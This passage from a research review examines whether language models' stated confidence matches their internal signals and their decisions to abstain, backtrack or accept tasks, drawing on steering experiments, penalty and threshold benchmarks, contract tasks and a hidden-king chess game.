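*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* avoids this ambiguity by computing its directions with a prompt that does not mention abstaining. Kumaran computed two directions from the post-answer state of Gemma 4 31B, one using the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and the other using the 100 answers with the highest answer probability and the 100 with the lowest.

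The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity between 0.35 and 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so a push along one would also have been a partial push along the other. Kumaran removed the overlap with a method called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from one direction the part that lies along the other:

$$v_{\text{stated}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{stated}} - (v_{\text{stated}} \cdot \hat{v}_{\text{prob}})\,\hat{v}_{\text{prob}}$$

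Here $\hat{v}_{\text{prob}}$ is the answer-probability direction scaled to length 1. He also did the subtraction with the two directions swapped. Each subtraction removed only 12% to 23% of the direction's squared length.

He then added one component at a time to the hidden state at the last token of the later decision prompt, scaled to 12% of the hidden state's length. On 200 questions not used to build the directions, pushing the stated-confidence component towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence made the model abstain less, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. Adding the answer-probability component also changed how often the model abstained.

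Pushing the hidden state at right angles to the answer-probability direction affected abstention, which would not have happened if the decision depended only on the state's position along that direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something else related to stated confidence can also affect abstention.

It is not good evidence for two separate causes, however. Each component is at right angles to the other original direction, but the two components are not at right angles to each other. Suppose that abstention depends on a single internal quantity, that its direction lies halfway between the two original directions, and that each of them is an imperfect estimate of it. Each component would then still point partly along the true direction, with a cosine of

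$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}}$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the similarity of the original directions. For similarities between 0.35 and 0.48, this comes to between 0.57 and 0.51. If the response is roughly linear, a push along either component would have a little over half the effect of a push along the true direction. One shared state would therefore produce the result Kumaran found, and so would two separate ones.

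The result also comes from only one model. Kumaran did not attempt the experiment on Gemma 3. At the layer where abstention was easiest to decode in that model, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.80, so removing the overlap would have left only 36% of each direction's squared length.

### Stated confidence and backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3, and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 (called Distill below). In 84% to 89% of runs, a model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. The action in this study is the model's choice after each proposal to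 commit to the answer or backtrack. The researchers measured backtracking by the probability that the next word is one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Such words followed more than half of the earlier proposals and fewer than 2% of the final ones.

To build the confidence direction, they interrupted the reasoning after each proposal and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took hidden states at the token just before the rating and subtracted the average for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ratings. They built the commitment direction without ratings, by comparing hidden states at the end of final proposals with those at the end of earlier proposals.

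The table shows how pushing the internal signal in each direction changed the backtracking probability and the stated rating. "Down" means towards low confidence or further reasoning, and "up" means towards high confidence or commitment.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking, down | Backtracking, up | Rating, down | Rating, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | confidence | +0.36 | −0.22 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
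| Olmo 3 | commitment | +0.26 | −0.30 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | confidence | +0.42 | −0.22 | −3.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 | commitment | +0.40 | −0.24 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Distill | confidence | +0.40 | −0.34 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| Distill | commitment | +0.43 | −0.38 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did, although the researchers built it without information about whether the model committed. But the commitment direction barely changed the rating. The rating differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points between steering one way and the other along the commitment direction, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction.

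Many proposals already had ratings near the maximum of 9, so the upward changes in the rating understate the difference between the two directions. When the researchers grouped proposals by initial rating, the commitment direction changed the average rating by less than one point in every group. The confidence direction raised it by more than two points in the groups that started lowest.

Two controls make simpler explanations less likely. The confidence direction might only have captured how likely the model was to backtrack, so Cheng and colleagues built another direction from the backtracking probability itself. That direction changed backtracking the most but, like the commitment direction, had little effect on the rating. The confidence direction might also have captured how far along the reasoning was, since ratings tend to rise towards the end. Matching high and low ratings by position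 removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

For each test, the researchers chose the dataset and layer that gave the best direction, so the vector that changed the rating was usually not the one that changed backtracking. The table therefore does not quite show that a single vector has both effects. However, the confidence directions from different datasets were similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

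### Why the transfer goes only one way

A likely explanation is that the commitment direction acts closer to the model's output. Cheng and colleagues identified the words that each direction makes more or less likely. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction had words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the commitment direction had the marker that ends the reasoning at one end and words like "However" at the other. Making "However" less likely would reduce backtracking but would have no obvious effect on a number from 0 to 9.

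The confidence direction affected backtracking most in the middle layers and less near the output, while the commitment direction stayed effective up to the final layers. Confidence could therefore be one of several inputs to a later signal that controls whether the model commits.

These results bear on whether stated confidence and action come from one internal state or from separate ones. The commitment direction changes little besides the action, as one would expect if the states were separate. But the confidence direction changes both the action and the stated confidence, and none of the directions tested in these experiments changes only the stated confidence. A shared internal state with a separate final step for the action would explain all these results.

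Even with such a shared source, the stated rating predicts the action weakly. Across all proposals in the three models, the rank correlation between the rating and whether the model then committed was 0.15. It was 0.22 when comparing proposals within the same run. The highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57, respectively, because committing is a yes-or-no outcome and most proposals are not final. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was 0.01.

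The stated rating may lose some of the information in the hidden state. On a test set with about equal numbers of final and earlier proposals, the hidden state's position along the confidence direction correlated with commitment at 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the stated rating. Models also commit for reasons other than confidence. Some runs ended with the model writing that it had spent a long time on the problem and would settle for its current answer.

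A direction that strongly changes an action when experimenters push along it may explain little of how that action varies in ordinary use. Distill's position along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether it committed, yet pushing along that direction changed backtracking more in Distill than in either of the other models. The direction was still relevant in Distill, because position along it correlated with the probability of a backtracking word, as it did in the other two models.

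The size of the added vector is another reason for caution. In the table, the vector is as long as the average hidden state at that layer, compared with at most 6% of the average length in the Gemma 3 experiment and 12% in Gemma 4. Adding a vector that long can move a hidden state well outside the range the model normally produces.

### Effects on length and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues also steered the models continuously as they wrote, with smaller pushes of 10% to 75% of the hidden state's length. When the steering began at one of the earlier proposals, pushing towards high confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and cut the number of further proposals by about four. Pushing towards low confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little, as one would expect if most of the extra proposals only repeated the first answer.

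Higher confidence tended to make a model keep its current answer, whether or not that answer was right, so the small overall change combines two opposing effects. When a model proposed a wrong answer to a question that it got right in other attempts, or later in the same one, it went on to reach the right answer 16% to 17% of the time without steering, 11% to 15% when pushed towards high confidence, and 18% to 19% when pushed towards low confidence. When a model proposed a correct answer to a question that it sometimes got wrong, the high-confidence push made Olmo 3 and Distill slightly more likely to finish with the right answer and made almost no difference in Qwen 3.

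Steering from the start of the reasoning reduced accuracy more. A push of 10% shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Olmo 3's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Letting the model write 5,000 tokens before steering began recovered much of the lost accuracy but also eliminated roughly half to two thirds of the reduction in length. Early in a solution, the model may still need to notice and abandon a bad approach, and high confidence makes it less likely to do so.

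### Removing a direction in Llama

Adding a direction shows that it can change an action, but not that the model depends on it. Ablation tests for dependence by removing the direction. In its simplest form, it subtracts whatever part of the hidden state lies along a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If the model needs the information along that direction, its behaviour should then change.

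*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* reports internal directions that track how uncertain the model is between the options of factual multiple-choice questions, as measured from its logits. These directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence, and to its decisions about whether to delegate. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated. This adds causal evidence to Ackerman's finding that most models delegate more when their output is more uncertain.

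Ablation had weaker and more selective effects. The study concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary". "Sufficient" here means that steering along them can change the decision, not that they alone determine it.

Ablation may have a weak effect for at least two reasons. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Gemma 3 does when it checks its answers for errors. Or these directions may play only a small part in ordinary delegation, which could depend more on cues such as a question's topic. Removing several candidate sources at once would help distinguish between these explanations. If the model relies on backup copies, removing them together should affect delegation much more than removing each one separately.

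It is also unclear how a model comes to use the same information for its reports and its decisions. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that training connects uncertainty information already in the model to both.

### Where the push is applied

Two results for Gemma 3 27B seem to conflict. Steering at the last token before the answer greatly changed how often the model abstained. But when Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered at the same position in their trivia task, the model's stated confidence did not change. The table lists both results with the others.

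| Model | Token where the push was applied | Output measured | Did the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | last token before the answer | answer or abstain, at the next token | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | last token before the answer | confidence rating, much later | no |
| Gemma 3 27B | token after the answer | confidence rating, much later | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | last token of the decision prompt | submit or abstain, at the next token | yes |
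| Three reasoning models | last token of a proposal | backtracking word, at the next token | yes |

The first two rows differ in how soon the model's response follows the push. In the abstention task, the model decides at the very next token, so the push acts directly on the decision. In the rating task, the answer is already written in the prompt, and the rating comes more than a hundred tokens later. A push before the answer could affect the rating only if attention carried its effect to later tokens, and apparently it did not.

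The tasks also differ in what the model can evaluate at that point, since only the abstention task lists possible answers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that steering at the first token of the answer did not affect the rating, while steering at the last token did. This fits the idea that the model evaluates an answer only once it is nearly complete.

So the contrast does not show that abstention and stated confidence depend on different internal states. To test whether they do, experimenters would have to add the same direction at the same token, on the same questions, and measure both abstention and stated confidence.

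In every experiment in the table that changed an action, the researchers pushed the hidden state at the token just before the model acted. These experiments show that the final step of the decision is sensitive to the direction, but not that a state formed earlier, such as the post-answer state, influences the decision when nobody interferes. Kumaran took his directions from the post-answer state of Gemma 4 but added them at the end of the decision prompt. None of these experiments changed the post-answer state and then measured whether the model withheld its answer, although this kind of test has worked for stated confidence.

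### Does the written number cause anything?

In the Gemma and reasoning-model experiments, the model's stated confidence was not in the text when the model acted. Kumaran collected Gemma 4's ratings in separate runs, and Cheng and colleagues collected the reasoning-model ratings in a side branch that was not in the context when the model continued its reasoning. The changes in abstention and backtracking therefore did not depend on a written number, though a number in the text could still affect the action.

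Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of confident words. They took proposed answers that the model had followed with a backtracking word, and added a sentence after each one that restated it confidently. This raised the share of runs that finished reasoning within 128 tokens by 16 percentage points in Olmo 3, 27 in Qwen 3 and 44 in Distill. Restating the answer neutrally raised it by 6, 18 and 24 points, so the confident wording accounts for roughly 9 to 20 points. Pushing the hidden state at a single token raised the share by 10 to 26 points.

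Like *Nudgeability*, this shows that experimenters can change a model's action by supplying confident words. But when a model writes its own confidence rating, the rating partly reflects its internal state, which could affect the action whether or not the rating does.

An experiment could separate the effects of internal and stated confidence by changing each independently. Suppose a model writes that it is 95% confident in an answer and must then decide whether to submit it. The experimenters would run the decision once with the 95% and once with 40% in its place, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They would then repeat both runs while steering the hidden state towards low confidence at the token just before the decision. If the written number matters, the model should submit less often after 40% than after 95%, with or without steering. If only the internal state matters, steering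 should change the decision and the number should make no difference.

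## Do models act differently when the required confidence or the cost of error changes?

Models sometimes become more cautious when a prompt demands more confidence, depending largely on how the prompt expresses the demand. When researchers stated a confidence threshold and raised it, four models abstained more often, though none applied the threshold exactly. When other researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer and left the models to work out the threshold, ten models still answered almost every question. In another experiment, models' decisions closely followed a number they had just written, but the researchers did not test whether changing the number would change the decision.

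### The confidence that a penalty requires

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If a model has probability $c$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$c \cdot 1 - (1-c)\lambda = c(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

This is at least zero, and therefore at least as good as abstaining, when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 10 requires a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91, and a penalty of 100 requires 0.99. The instruction "act only if you are at least 90% sure" corresponds to a penalty of 9.

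As the penalty grows, the required confidence rises quickly at first and then levels off. A model that states its confidence in multiples of 5 should therefore behave identically at every penalty from 20 to 100, because each requires more than 95% and only a stated 100% meets that. But its behavior should differ greatly between a penalty of 0.1, which requires only 9%, and a penalty of 10.

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the confidence is. If a model states 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, following the rule means answering when the penalty is 10, which loses 2.3 points per answer on average.

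### A penalty that ten models ignored

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models follow this rule, using their RiskEval framework. They gave ten 2025 models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They told each model the scoring, including a penalty between 0.1 and 100, but not the threshold that the penalty implied. The model had to give its best answer and a numeric confidence, or it could write "ABSTAIN" instead.

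The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers were wrong, answering almost everything lost the models many points. With a penalty of 10, a model that answers every question and is right 10% of the time loses an average of 8.9 points per question.

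The researchers measured policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model's decision matched the one the rule gives for its stated confidence. The table gives the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The score is the average points per question divided by $1+\lambda$, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score |
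|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | −0.775 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | −0.790 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | −0.517 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.875 | 0.373 | −0.862 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.274 | −0.842 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | −0.537 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | −0.688 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.181 | −0.795 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | −0.853 |
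| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | −0.610 |

A model can have high consistency and still make poor decisions. Because the models nearly always answered, their consistency was roughly the share of questions on which they stated a confidence above the required level. A model could score a perfect 1 by answering every question and always stating 100% confidence. Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency but a calibration error of 0.73, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the lowest consistency and the lowest calibration error, 0.47.

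Some of the mismatches were also small. Whenever a decision broke the rule, the researchers recorded the gap between the stated confidence and the required level. Based on their averages, the gap was typically about 7 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini, as it would be if the model kept stating 90% when the penalty required between 91% and 99%. For GPT-5-nano, the gap was about 46 points. It often stated a confidence of about 50% and answered anyway, which is much clearer evidence that it did not act on its stated confidence.

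Consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and fell sharply from 10 upwards. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour. But a model that answered every question at every penalty would produce the same drop, because the required confidence rises from 83% at a penalty of 5 to 91% at a penalty of 10, and many of the stated confidences lie in or below that range.

When a model's decisions don't match its stated confidence, the stated confidence is sometimes the mistake. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.81 at the higher penalties and had a consistency of only 0.02. But its calibration error implies that it was correct about 97% of the time, so its stated confidence was too low and it was right to answer at a penalty of 10.

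The researchers also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the instruction was weaker than it sounds. The researchers didn't specify how much confidence was enough, and they still asked for the model's best answer. They also asked for the answer before the confidence, so a model that followed this order had already answered when it stated its confidence.

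### Telling the model the threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told the models what confidence threshold to use in the last phase of their experiment with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions as before. The prompt told the model to choose an answer and to rate the probability that it was right from 0 to 100, without outputting the rating. If its confidence was above a threshold $T$, the model was to output the number of its answer. Otherwise it was to output "5", which stood for a request for advice from an all-knowing model. The threshold ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

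All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. GPT-4o's remaining answers also became more accurate, though only by about 1 percentage point for every 10 points on the threshold. To see how the models combined the threshold with their own confidence, the researchers fitted the curve

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

Conf is again the calibrated answer probability from the first round. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is zero. With the difficulty term set aside, that happens at the threshold

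$$T^* = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times \text{Conf}, \qquad \text{scale} = -\frac{\beta_C}{\beta_T}, \quad \text{shift} = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_T}$$

A model that followed the instruction literally, and whose confidence matched the calibrated answer probability, would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. Solving for confidence gives its effective threshold for any threshold in the prompt:

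$$\text{Conf} = \frac{T + 97.6}{1.80}$$

At an instructed threshold of 50%, the formula gives 147.6/1.80, or 82%, so GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain only when its calibrated confidence reached 82%. The required confidence was almost 99% at an instructed threshold of 80%, and still 54% at a threshold of 0%, where practically any answer qualifies. At 90% the formula gives 104%, so GPT-4o would have been more likely to abstain than to answer even with complete confidence.

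GPT-4o switched gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. At an instructed confidence threshold of 50%, according to the fitted curve, it abstained on about 27% of questions when its confidence was 99% and answered about 27% when its confidence was 65%.

The other models had different fits:

| Model | Scale | Shift | Effective threshold at an instructed 50% | Effective threshold at an instructed 80% |
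|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 69% | 89% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 56% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 74% | above 100% |

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues single out DeepSeek as close to the ideal, a result that depends on setting the difficulty term to zero. That setting describes only the questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 of the runs used to measure difficulty. The term is small for GPT-4o and Qwen. For DeepSeek, at average difficulty, it moves the line by about 21 points and lowers the effective thresholds to about 36% and 65%, so DeepSeek answered typical questions too readily. The same adjustment lowers Gemma's effective threshold at an instructed 50% from 74% to about 61%.

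DeepSeek's decisions were also the least predictable of the four. Predicting them from the threshold, confidence and difficulty together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for Qwen, 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Gemma. A model with a nearly perfect scale can therefore still be hard to control with a threshold.

### Does the model compare its confidence with the threshold?

A model may abstain more at a high threshold because it treats the threshold as a general request for caution, not because it compares the threshold with its confidence. It would then abstain more on every question, however sure it was. Gemma comes closest to this. The threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.342 for its decisions, and adding its confidence raised this only to 0.368. For GPT-4o, adding confidence more than doubled the pseudo-R², from 0.105 to 0.241, so its decisions depended much more on how sure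 it was about each question.

The fitted curve can't show whether even GPT-4o compares its confidence with the threshold, because the curve adds their separate effects. Low confidence and a high threshold could each make the model more likely to abstain without any comparison between them.

GPT-4o's odd scale and shift may also have a more charitable explanation. The prompt asked the model to rate its confidence silently, so nobody knows what rating it used. If the rating was 50 when the calibrated answer probability was 82, and 80 when the probability was 99, GPT-4o would have followed the instruction faithfully, but with a lower confidence estimate than the researchers used. A scale other than 1 could therefore mean that a model gives its confidence the wrong weight, or that the researchers measured a different confidence from the one it used.

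The researchers had collected stated confidence in a separate run, which allows a partial check. In an analysis that also included the threshold and question features, stated confidence predicted Gemma's decisions better than answer probability did (a pseudo-R² of 0.425 against 0.395). It predicted GPT-4o's decisions less well (0.224 against 0.262) and Qwen's about equally well. For DeepSeek, it added almost nothing once answer probability was included. So using stated confidence instead of answer probability would not show all four models following the instruction.

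The researchers conclude that the threshold changes the decision rule and leaves the model's confidence fundamentally unchanged. Their main evidence is that first-round confidence kept predicting abstention at every threshold. But they measured that confidence before the model saw any threshold, so no threshold could have altered it. RiskEval tests more directly whether a demand for caution distorts confidence, because its models knew the penalty when they stated their confidence. Their stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty changed, but so did their decisions.

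### The prompt that barely worked on Gemma

Gemma's results come from a different prompt. With the wording used for the other three models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%, and on about a third above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect with that wording, so those results alone would have suggested that Gemma ignores confidence thresholds.

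The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate, 100%. Its content is almost the same as the original's. It tells the model to judge its chance of being right on a scale of 0 to 100, keep the judgement internal, and output "5" to get help if the judgement is below the threshold.

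Choosing the prompt this way guaranteed a large effect at the top of the range, so the size of Gemma's response to the threshold means little. It didn't guarantee that confidence would predict which questions Gemma skipped at a given threshold, but it did, weakly. The main lesson is that a negative result may depend on the prompt's wording, since changing a few words made an unresponsive model responsive.

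### Why the two experiments disagree

The penalty experiment and the threshold experiment differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Penalty experiment (RiskEval) | Threshold experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement in the prompt | a penalty for wrong answers | a confidence threshold |
| Output | an answer in the model's own words, plus a confidence | a single digit |
| How to abstain | write "ABSTAIN" | choose option 5 |
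| What abstaining brings | 0 points | advice from an all-knowing model |
| Confidence rating | written down | kept silent |

One possible explanation is that the models did not convert the penalty into a confidence threshold. In RiskEval, a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for a confidence of 91%, and the prompt did not suggest the calculation. The arithmetic is easy for a reasoning model, so DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next-Thinking could probably do it, but they may not have tried. The missing step could matter more for the smaller models, which did not reason at length.

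The wording of the two prompts also encouraged opposite behavior. RiskEval asked for the model's best answer and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring, while the threshold prompt spelled out when to abstain and presented abstaining as a way to get help. Models train on many prompts that ask for an answer and very few where declining is better, so they probably answer when asked for their best answer. Gemma's case shows that wording alone can have an effect this large, as does the earlier finding that GPT-4o's abstention rate halved when Kumaran removed an appeal to caution.

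Differences between the models are a weaker explanation. The two experiments had no models in common, but both included close relatives, such as members of the Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3 families. Model differences also can't explain Gemma's results, because the same Gemma model was tested with both prompts.

The two results are compatible if models can follow an explicit threshold under a suitable prompt but don't derive one from a penalty unless something prompts them to. To test this, researchers could give the same models the same questions twice, once with "a wrong answer loses 10 points" and once with "answer only if you are at least 91% sure". The two instructions are equivalent, so any difference in abstention would come from how the prompt expresses the requirement.

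### Contracts with a price on failure

A model may behave differently when it has to decide whether to attempt a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered Llama, GPT and Claude models nine contracts in sequence, each for a short programming task. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so the rational threshold for accepting a contract was 50% confidence. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The prompt included earlier contracts and their outcomes.

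For each contract, the model wrote how likely it was to succeed and then, in the same line, YES or NO. These decisions followed the written number closely. The researchers grouped the contracts by the profit the model had made so far, found the threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group, and counted how many decisions matched it, with acceptances above and refusals below. For every model, nearly all did.

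That measure is misleadingly high for models that nearly always make the same choice. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold below every number it writes will classify 95% of the decisions correctly, even if the number has nothing to do with the choice. The result is more informative for models that refused a substantial share of the contracts.

The models were also stricter than the payoffs required. With equal stakes, somebody who values every dollar the same should accept at 50%. Barkan and colleagues estimated how each model valued money from the threshold it used, by solving

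$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $w$ is the profit so far, $u$ is the value the model places on it, and $p_T$ is the threshold. Every model came out as risk averse, which in this equation means that it required a stated likelihood above 50%.

Risk aversion could explain this, and so could a correction for overconfidence. All the models overestimated their chances, and applying a high threshold to an inflated estimate has the same effect as applying a sensible threshold to an accurate one. For example, by the fifth contract Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, the same share a perfect forecaster would accept. Its stated likelihoods had fallen much less and were still too high on average, so its willingness to act had adjusted to its failures better than its stated confidence had. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 adjusted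 neither its willingness to act nor its stated confidence, and its profit stayed near zero.

The stakes never changed in the experiment, so it can't show whether models would respond to a higher cost of failure. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, to keep those models from solving the task before estimating their chances.

### Bets and inferred beliefs

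In a prediction market, the price sets the confidence a buyer needs. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying only if its price is below the buyer's probability for the event, so a model that states 70% should buy at 60 cents but not at 80. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence models give in static tests with their behavior in interactive settings and concluded that the two do not align. They found mismatches in market betting, decisions about using tools, and responses to users who challenged the models.

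*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It tests whether a model's actions are structured enough for a hidden belief to predict them, using decisions that depend on an unknown fact with two possible values. It finds that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of such beliefs, especially in highly capable models. If that holds up, some of the mismatches seen in older or smaller models may shrink as models improve.

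The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as failures. A model could base all its choices on one stable belief and still apply an odd threshold to it, as GPT-4o did when its instructed threshold was 50%. Its choices would often break the rational rule, but its belief would still predict them well. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) draws a related distinction, pointing out that a decision maker can truthfully report the beliefs it acts on even if those beliefs break the laws of probability.

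How closely a model's actions match its confidence also depends on when the two are measured. Pal and colleagues took the confidence from one setting and the action from another. Barkan and colleagues collected both in a single line of text and found a much closer match.

### A chess game with a hidden king

A model can state its confidence and choose an action in the same reply, yet the two can be poorly connected. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a variant of chess in which each side can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, the one that holds this status. On every turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The software logged the true location, so Joshi could check the probabilities afterwards.

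Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares where it had put the probability of the royal piece being there at 50% or higher, and it was right once (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). Other models were right more often, though they made few such captures: 2 of 14 for GPT-5-mini, 7 of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash (4 of 10 when it could write longer replies), and 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

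If an operator had let Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite try to take the royal piece whenever it was at least 50% sure of the location, the rule would have approved all 62 attempts. Applying a threshold is risky when the confidence number is unreliable. The rational rule would have failed too, since it also depends on the probability being accurate.

However, the game was extremely hard. Once the rules no longer revealed the royal piece's location, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably did better than treating every piece as equally likely to be royal. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be the royal one, which makes the sample harder still. A low success rate was therefore unavoidable, but the model was wrong to state high confidence when nothing justified it.

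The 61 other captures weren't necessarily bad moves either, because taking an ordinary piece is often good in chess. Joshi looked at 91 captures for which the model had named at least two possible locations, and in 73.6% of them it captured on a square it had not named. Captures landed on named squares about as often as they would by chance. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares, captured on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the royal piece happened to be there.

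The 1-in-62 figure therefore measures how badly calibrated the stated probabilities were. The captures on unnamed squares are better evidence of whether the model acted on its stated beliefs, and they suggest that it mostly chose its captures for other reasons. But the prompt limited how many squares the model could name, so it may have considered some of the squares it didn't name.

### Does writing the number down change the next action?

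Stated confidence matched action most closely in the contract experiment, where the model wrote its number immediately before deciding. In RiskEval the prompt asked for the number after the answer, and in the threshold experiment the model was not supposed to write one. Writing the number first may have led the model to use it in deciding, but the closer match could also be explained by the contract experiment's different task, its equal stakes, or its prompt, which repeatedly urged the model to decline when unsure.

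Barkan and colleagues take the match as support for models reporting their confidence reliably, but the written number could also influence the decision. Once a model has written "85%", NO would seem inconsistent, so a model trained to continue text plausibly may write YES for that reason. A high number would then lead the model to accept whether or not it reflected anything the model had computed about the task. Honest reporting, the influence of the written number, or both could explain the close match.

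Experimenters could use the contracts for the test proposed earlier, changing the written number and leaving the rest of the text alone. They could record the probability of YES for every number from 0 to 100, on an easy task and on a hard one. If only the written number matters, the curves for the two tasks should be the same. Asking only for YES or NO, without a number, would show whether writing the number changes how often the model accepts.

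Another version of this test would remove the earlier likelihoods from the prompt but keep the results. By the ninth contract, the prompt contains both for the eight previous contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's growing caution might come from seeing its failures, or from seeing high likelihoods followed by failures, and this version would distinguish the two.

Wang and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues, Joshi, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues either left the model's stated confidence number unchanged or never had the model write one. These four studies therefore don't show what happens when that number is edited or deleted, though other researchers may have tested this. The closest evidence still comes from experiments in which researchers inserted confident or doubtful sentences.

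## What does a gap between the signals mean for a threshold that a model reports about itself?

A model that reports acting only when it is at least 90% sure may follow that rule and still often be wrong when it acts, because its stated confidence can be too high. It may also break the rule often and still be right 90% of the time. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the model acts when its stated confidence is at least 90% and not otherwise, whether it is right 90% of the time when it acts, and whether the rule it describes is the one that determines its decisions.

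### Two invented cases

The counts in this table are invented. Each model faces 100 situations, states its confidence in each, and then acts or holds back.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| States 90% or more and acts | 45 | 40 |
| States 90% or more and holds back | 5 | 40 |
| States less than 90% and acts | 5 | 0 |
| States less than 90% and holds back | 45 | 20 |
| Decisions that match the rule | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
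| Actions that are right | 29 of 50 (58%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Model A follows its rule in 90 situations, but only 58% of its actions are right. Model B follows its rule in 60, but 90% of its actions are right. With the matching penalty of 9 points for each wrong action, model A loses 160 points overall and model B breaks even.

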